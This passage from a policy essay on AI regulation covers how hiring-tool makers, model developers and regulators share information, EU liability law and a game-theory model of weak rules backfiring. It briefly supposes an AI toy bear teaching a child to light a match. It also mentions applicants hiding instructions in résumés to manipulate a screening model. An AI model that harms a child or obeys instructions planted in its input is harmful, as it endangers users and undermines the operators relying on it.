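The first premise is true of only some information. The screening company will act on a model's retirement date even if no law requires it, because its product would otherwise stop working. The company has less reason to act on a report that two groups' scores have different spreads, because its product will run just as smoothly if it ignores the report.

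The queries for the fairness test described earlier would cost about $395 on Claude Opus 5.5, so their cost is a weaker obstacle than it looks. Repairs and delay cost more. Suppose the test reveals a gap that takes six weeks to fix, and an employer is waiting to sign a contract worth €60,000 a year. The company loses about €6,900 in revenue from that customer during the delay, and may lose the customer to a competitor that didn't test.

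The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which seems right for hiring. If an employer has 100 applicants for one job and its screening tool wrongly rejects 4% of them at random, four people lose their chance, but the employer still has 96 applicants. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of 96 is on average only about 0.015 standard deviations worse than the best of 100. If the tool instead rejected everyone in a group that made up a tenth of the applicants, the expected loss would still be only about 0.04 standard deviations. No employer would notice a loss that small, so none would complain to the screening company.

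With a writing assistant, the person who gets the bad output is also the customer and can cancel, so information sharing might work well without any special rules.

Employers have other reasons to care, including reputation and existing discrimination law. Workday is already in court over its screening tools, without any need for an AI statute. So part of Engler's condition may already hold for hiring. But to sue, applicants have to find out that software rejected them and that it treated other people differently, and few can. The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage testing, since a written report of an unfair gap might later help the applicants' lawyers. A duty to test before sale applies whether or not applicants discover anything, and it stops the company from choosing not to test.

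The argument shows that somebody, though not necessarily a legislature, has to impose a requirement. A large employer could refuse to buy a product that comes without a fairness report. Small employers probably won't, so a product sold mostly to them would need a legal rule.

### Deliberate misuse

The discussion so far assumes that the downstream developer wants its product to work properly. Engler treated malicious use as a separate problem, citing a scam in which fraudsters cloned a chief executive's voice to obtain a $240,000 transfer. A fraudster who sets up a fake recruitment service to collect applicants' bank details has no use for advice on avoiding harm, and could use the model developer's test results to pick the most convincing model.

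In his 2022 article, Engler conceded that his proposal to transfer models would not reduce such misuse and would probably make it slightly worse. He thought no measure applied to the model itself could prevent it, because anyone can retrain a well-designed model on hateful material. Three months later, in the Brookings commentary, he was a little more hopeful, because companies that host models can filter the training data, monitor users and suspend repeat offenders. He compared the likely effect to content moderation on social media, where even the best systems stop only some of the banned material.

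The exception is misuse in which a user attacks the product. When an applicant hides instructions in a résumé, for example, the screening company is the target, and attack texts from the model developer would help it defend itself. Sharing has no value, however, against a company that builds a product to harm people.

Williams and colleagues similarly expect up-to-date information along the chain to help with accidental harm, but think catastrophic misuse may call for extensive testing of some models. They also think monitoring can help against deliberate changes.

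### Would rules on the final system be enough?

If the final system needs rules, perhaps those rules are enough. Regulated buyers would insist on evidence from their suppliers, so the rules would also influence model developers without placing any duty on them.

The approach is attractive because a regulator would deal with one company per product, as under Engler's transfer proposal, and the law would not apply to a model that only recommends clothes. It also would not require guarantees that model developers can't give. Engler doubted that a company could run a proper risk management system for a model with thousands of unknown uses.

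The Future of Life Institute replied that the terms on offer in 2023 gave buyers no enforceable assurances. But the AI Act wasn't yet law, so no buyer had duties under its high-risk rules to pass on. The terms show that the market hadn't produced assurances without regulation, but they don't show whether regulated buyers would obtain them.

The institute's point about bargaining power is stronger. The screening company would pay the developer about $1,520 a year to screen 100,000 applications on Opus 5.5. If an engineer's time costs $100 an hour, spending two days on the company's questions would cost the developer more than that, so it would do better to lose the customer. But if 300 similar companies asked the same question, together they would be paying about $456,000 a year, and one answer could serve them all.

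Rules on final systems would probably lead model developers to share information that many buyers need, such as error rates by language. They would help less with a question that only one product raises. A small company with an unusual product needs either a legal right to an answer or enough access to the model to find the answer itself.

### Duties on model developers, and perhaps on others

Williams and colleagues assume that governments will regulate the developers of the most powerful models, and ask what to do about companies that modify those models. There are many such companies. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models grew from more than 1,000 customer organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023.

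Modifying a finished model can also make it much more capable. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most of the techniques studied raised a model's test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A developer that tests only the model it releases may therefore underestimate what the model can do after customers modify it.

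They compare these options:

| Option | Case for it | Case against it |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on downstream developers | A regulator can act directly against a dangerous change, and companies know what they have to do | Too many companies to supervise; small ones may leave the market or lack the access to find the risk |
| Duties on model developers | Fewer companies, with more money; many already monitor use and restrict changes | They can't foresee every change, may ban useful ones, and can't control a model that people have downloaded |
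| Liability law | Covers harms nobody foresaw, and acts only on harm that has happened | Victims struggle to prove what went wrong, and the law develops slowly |
| Voluntary guidance | Needs no new law; customers can cite it when they ask for information | Many companies may ignore it |

Williams and colleagues expect that duties on model developers will be necessary, because these developers can restrict risky changes, screen customers and leave a safety margin in their tests. They would add duties for downstream developers only if those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Before adding those duties, they want governments to issue guidance and investigate whether modified models have caused actual harms. They admit that verifiable examples are "surprisingly scarce", perhaps because harms are hard to trace to a modification.

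They also sketch which downstream developers a law might cover. The original model would already have to be regulated. The company would also have to know that it had significantly changed the model's safeguards, or have another reason, such as a warning from the model developer, to think its changes created an unacceptable risk. It would then register with an authority and show that the modified model is safe enough.

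These duties would probably not apply to the screening company. Fine-tuning a model on graded résumés may weaken its safeguards, but the company would not be doing so knowingly, and a hiring model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. The product could still reject applicants unfairly. The proposal addresses what malicious users could do with a modified model, whereas the AI Act's high-risk rules address how a company uses it. If a country adopted only the proposal, nobody would be checking the screening product's pass rates.

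Williams and colleagues note that a law regulating downstream developers may also have to require the original model's developer to share documentation, because downstream developers may need information about that model to comply.

### Making companies pay for harm

The law can make companies pay when a product hurts someone and let them decide how to prevent harm, instead of telling them what to test. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), takes this approach. It applies to products that first reach the EU market after 8 December 2026 (in May 2026, the EU corrected the date from 9 December). An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was at fault.

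Software now counts as a product under the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). According to its explanatory recitals, this holds even if customers only reach the software through the cloud, and the law should treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The makers of defective components are liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The recitals don't name general-purpose models. A hosted model that a product depends on would probably count as a component, but a court will have to settle that.

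Suppose a toymaker sells a bear in the EU like the teddy bear described earlier. The bear explains to a child how to light a match, and the child gets burned. The family could claim full compensation from the toymaker or, if a defect in the model made the toy defective, from the model developer. If the toymaker is outside the EU, the family could also claim from the importer. Neither the toymaker nor the developer could use its terms of service to limit what it owes the family. Those terms may still affect how the companies split the compensation, which the directive leaves largely to national law.

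The model developer would have a defence if the fault lay in the toy's design or in the toymaker's instructions. It might argue that the toymaker had put a chatbot for adults into a bear. The two companies' exchanges would then matter as evidence. A dated warning from the developer that safeguards weaken in long conversations would help its defence, while an unanswered question from the toymaker about children would help the toymaker. Neither could rely on a warning label, because the recitals state that warnings don't make a defective product safe.

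The directive also deals with part of the proof problem that Williams and colleagues raise. Once the family has shown that its claim is plausible, the court can order the company it is suing to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. This can include documents that the company has to compile for the purpose. The court presumes a defect in any of these cases, unless the company proves otherwise:

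- The company doesn't hand over the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. A product that lacks legally required logs falls under this too.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

The court can also presume that there was a defect, or that it caused the harm, if the family shows this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The family doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

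A company gains little by staying ignorant under these rules. It can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but what the company itself knew is irrelevant. That gives a toymaker a good reason to ask its supplier for test results. The directive doesn't guarantee that the toymaker will get them, even in court, because national law decides what a company outside the lawsuit has to disclose. If the family sues only the toymaker, it might have no access to the model developer's records.

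However, the directive offers almost no help to applicants rejected by the screening product. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property and loss of private data. Its recitals exclude claims based solely on discrimination or purely financial loss, and an applicant who wrongly loses an interview has suffered one or both of these. The applicant might have a claim if the rejection caused a medically recognised psychological injury, but would have to show that a defect in the software caused it. Otherwise, the applicant must rely on discrimination, data protection or national liability law, without the directive's help in getting evidence.

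The EU proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the value chain. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that lawmakers are split over whether to bring such rules back. For now, liability could plausibly substitute for rules on a talking toy, but it would be a poor substitute for rules on a hiring tool.

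### A model in which a weak rule makes products less safe

All these positions assume that a rule for the final system at least does no harm. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to show that it can. Their game has a model developer, a downstream developer and a regulator, and it goes as follows:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for one company, both or neither.
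2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The model developer decides how safe to make the model.
4. The downstream developer decides how much safety to add.
5. The product earns revenue, which rises with its safety.

Either company can withdraw, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, the companies split the revenue equally and each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. If *m* is the safety of the model and *S* the safety of the final system, the profits are:

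Model developer: ½*S* − *m*²

Downstream developer: ½*S* − (*S* − *m*)²

The squared terms are the costs of making something safer, and each further improvement costs more than the last. Without regulation, the downstream developer does best by adding 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives. The model developer knows this and does best by investing 0.25 too. The final system reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns about 0.19.

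Now the regulator requires the downstream developer, and nobody else, to reach a safety level of 0.49. The product was already safer than that, but the rule lets the model developer invest nothing. The downstream developer would earn zero by withdrawing and 0.005 by doing all the work itself, so it does the work and stops at 0.49. The model developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product is less safe than it was without the rule.

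The fall can be larger. In this version, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the downstream developer lowers safety to that minimum, so a minimum of 0.38 would cut safety by almost a quarter. If the minimum is below 0.375, the model developer does better to carry on as before. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every split of the revenue that gives both companies a share, some weak rule of this kind backfires. The range of harmful rules is wider when the model developer takes more of the revenue.

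Strong rules have a different effect. The last two rows below compare a high minimum for the downstream developer alone with minimums for both companies. The third row is calculated from the paper's formulas, and the fourth is one of the paper's own examples.

| Minimum safety level | Safety of the model | Safety of the final system | Model developer's profit | Downstream developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
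| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 for the downstream developer | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 1 for the downstream developer | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the model developer, 1 for the downstream developer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When both companies must meet minimum safety levels, each earns more than it did without regulation. They would have liked to agree on this level of safety themselves, but neither could trust the other. Once the model developer had invested, the downstream developer would have profited by doing less than it promised. The rule makes that promise believable by requiring the downstream developer to keep it.

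The third row bears on the debate about whether rules on final systems also lead model developers to invest more. At a minimum of 1, the downstream developer can't afford to comply alone, so the model developer has to invest more than it would without regulation or lose the sale. In this version, that happens only when the minimum is above about 0.93. Below that level, the model developer invests less than it would without regulation, and the downstream developer makes up the difference. A high enough minimum still makes the product safe, but it leaves the downstream developer with no profit, and a real company in that position might well give up.

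How far this applies to the screening product depends on several assumptions, most importantly that buyers pay more for a safer product. The employer in the earlier example would hardly notice an unfair rejection, so the screening company may earn almost nothing from fairness. If nobody invests in fairness, a weak rule can't reduce that investment. A weak rule could therefore backfire mainly where the market already rewards safety to some degree.

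The model also treats safety as a single quantity that either company can add to. In practice, the screening company can compensate for a poor résumé reader by building a better parser, but it can't easily undo a bias from the AI model's training. The model also assumes that nobody cheats or misunderstands the rule.

In the game, the downstream developer also knows exactly how safe the model is before it decides what to do. Even with this perfect sharing, the model developer cuts its effort. Better information can't fix that because the problem is what each company gains.

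A hiring rule could in principle have this effect. In the earlier example of a small gap, the ratio of the two groups' pass rates was 0.85. A law that required only 0.8 would let the model developer do less about bias and leave the screening company to keep the ratio above 0.8. But a developer with thousands of customers in other fields probably wouldn't change its training because of one rule for hiring tools. The danger would be greater if weak rules covered most of its market. Laufer and colleagues found that, in a version with three downstream developers in different fields, setting the same minimum for all three lowered safety in two of them.

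Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which companies invest in both performance and safety. Rules backfired when they were weak and fell mostly on the downstream developer, while both companies gained when the rules fell about equally on them. These results are calculations and use no data from real companies. They are a good reason to set the requirement for the final system above what the market already delivers, but a weaker reason to expect any particular law to fail.

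### The EU's delay as a test

The EU has unintentionally set up something like a trial of Engler's claim. Regulators have been able to enforce model developers' documentation duties since August 2026, but the high-risk rules won't apply to hiring tools until December 2027. For those 16 months, a company that makes a hiring tool has a right to information about the model it builds on but no duty under the high-risk rules to use it.

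The 2026 amendments sharpen the contrast. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they extend a legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, which previously covered only the providers of high-risk systems. The safeguards are strict, and a company must consider artificial or non-sensitive data first. But the amendments don't oblige anyone to look for bias, so the screening company can decide whether to run the test.

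If Engler is right, few makers of hiring tools will ask for more than the standard documentation or test thoroughly until the deadline approaches. Researchers could survey a sample of them now and another after December 2027. If 30% had run a fairness test at the first survey and 50% at the second, about 90 companies in each would be enough to detect the rise, using the same significance and power as before:

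*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.50 − 0.30)² ≈ 90

Companies may exaggerate in a survey, so researchers would do better to send matched résumés through the products and compare the results at the two dates. Either way, somebody has to collect the first set of figures before the rules take effect.

A rise wouldn't prove that the rules caused it, because models change quickly and a new one might be fairer for other reasons. Companies also prepare early, so some of the effect will appear before the deadline and a before-and-after comparison will understate it. Products already on the market stay exempt unless their makers change them substantially, so they could serve as a comparison group. But a company with a weak product has a strong incentive to launch it before the deadline, which would make the exempt products look worse than the regulated ones even if the rules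 had no effect. AI in medical devices could serve as another comparison group until its high-risk rules start in August 2028, although those devices have long had their own safety rules.

If companies do little with the documentation during the delay, that wouldn't show that sharing is useless without regulation. The standard form contains no test results, and the companies might have acted on better information.

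The delay is a better test of whether pressure from buyers alone can make suppliers share information. In December 2027, the rules for hiring tools and the suppliers' duty to help under Article 25 start on the same day, so any later improvement in what suppliers provide could come from either. Until then, buyers preparing for the high-risk rules have a reason to ask for information, but suppliers have no Article 25 duty to provide it. If model developers start giving their customers error rates and results by group before December 2027, beyond what Article 53 requires, that would be the best evidence so far that demand from regulated buyers can make suppliers share. The screening company can contribute to this evidence by asking now and keeping the replies.
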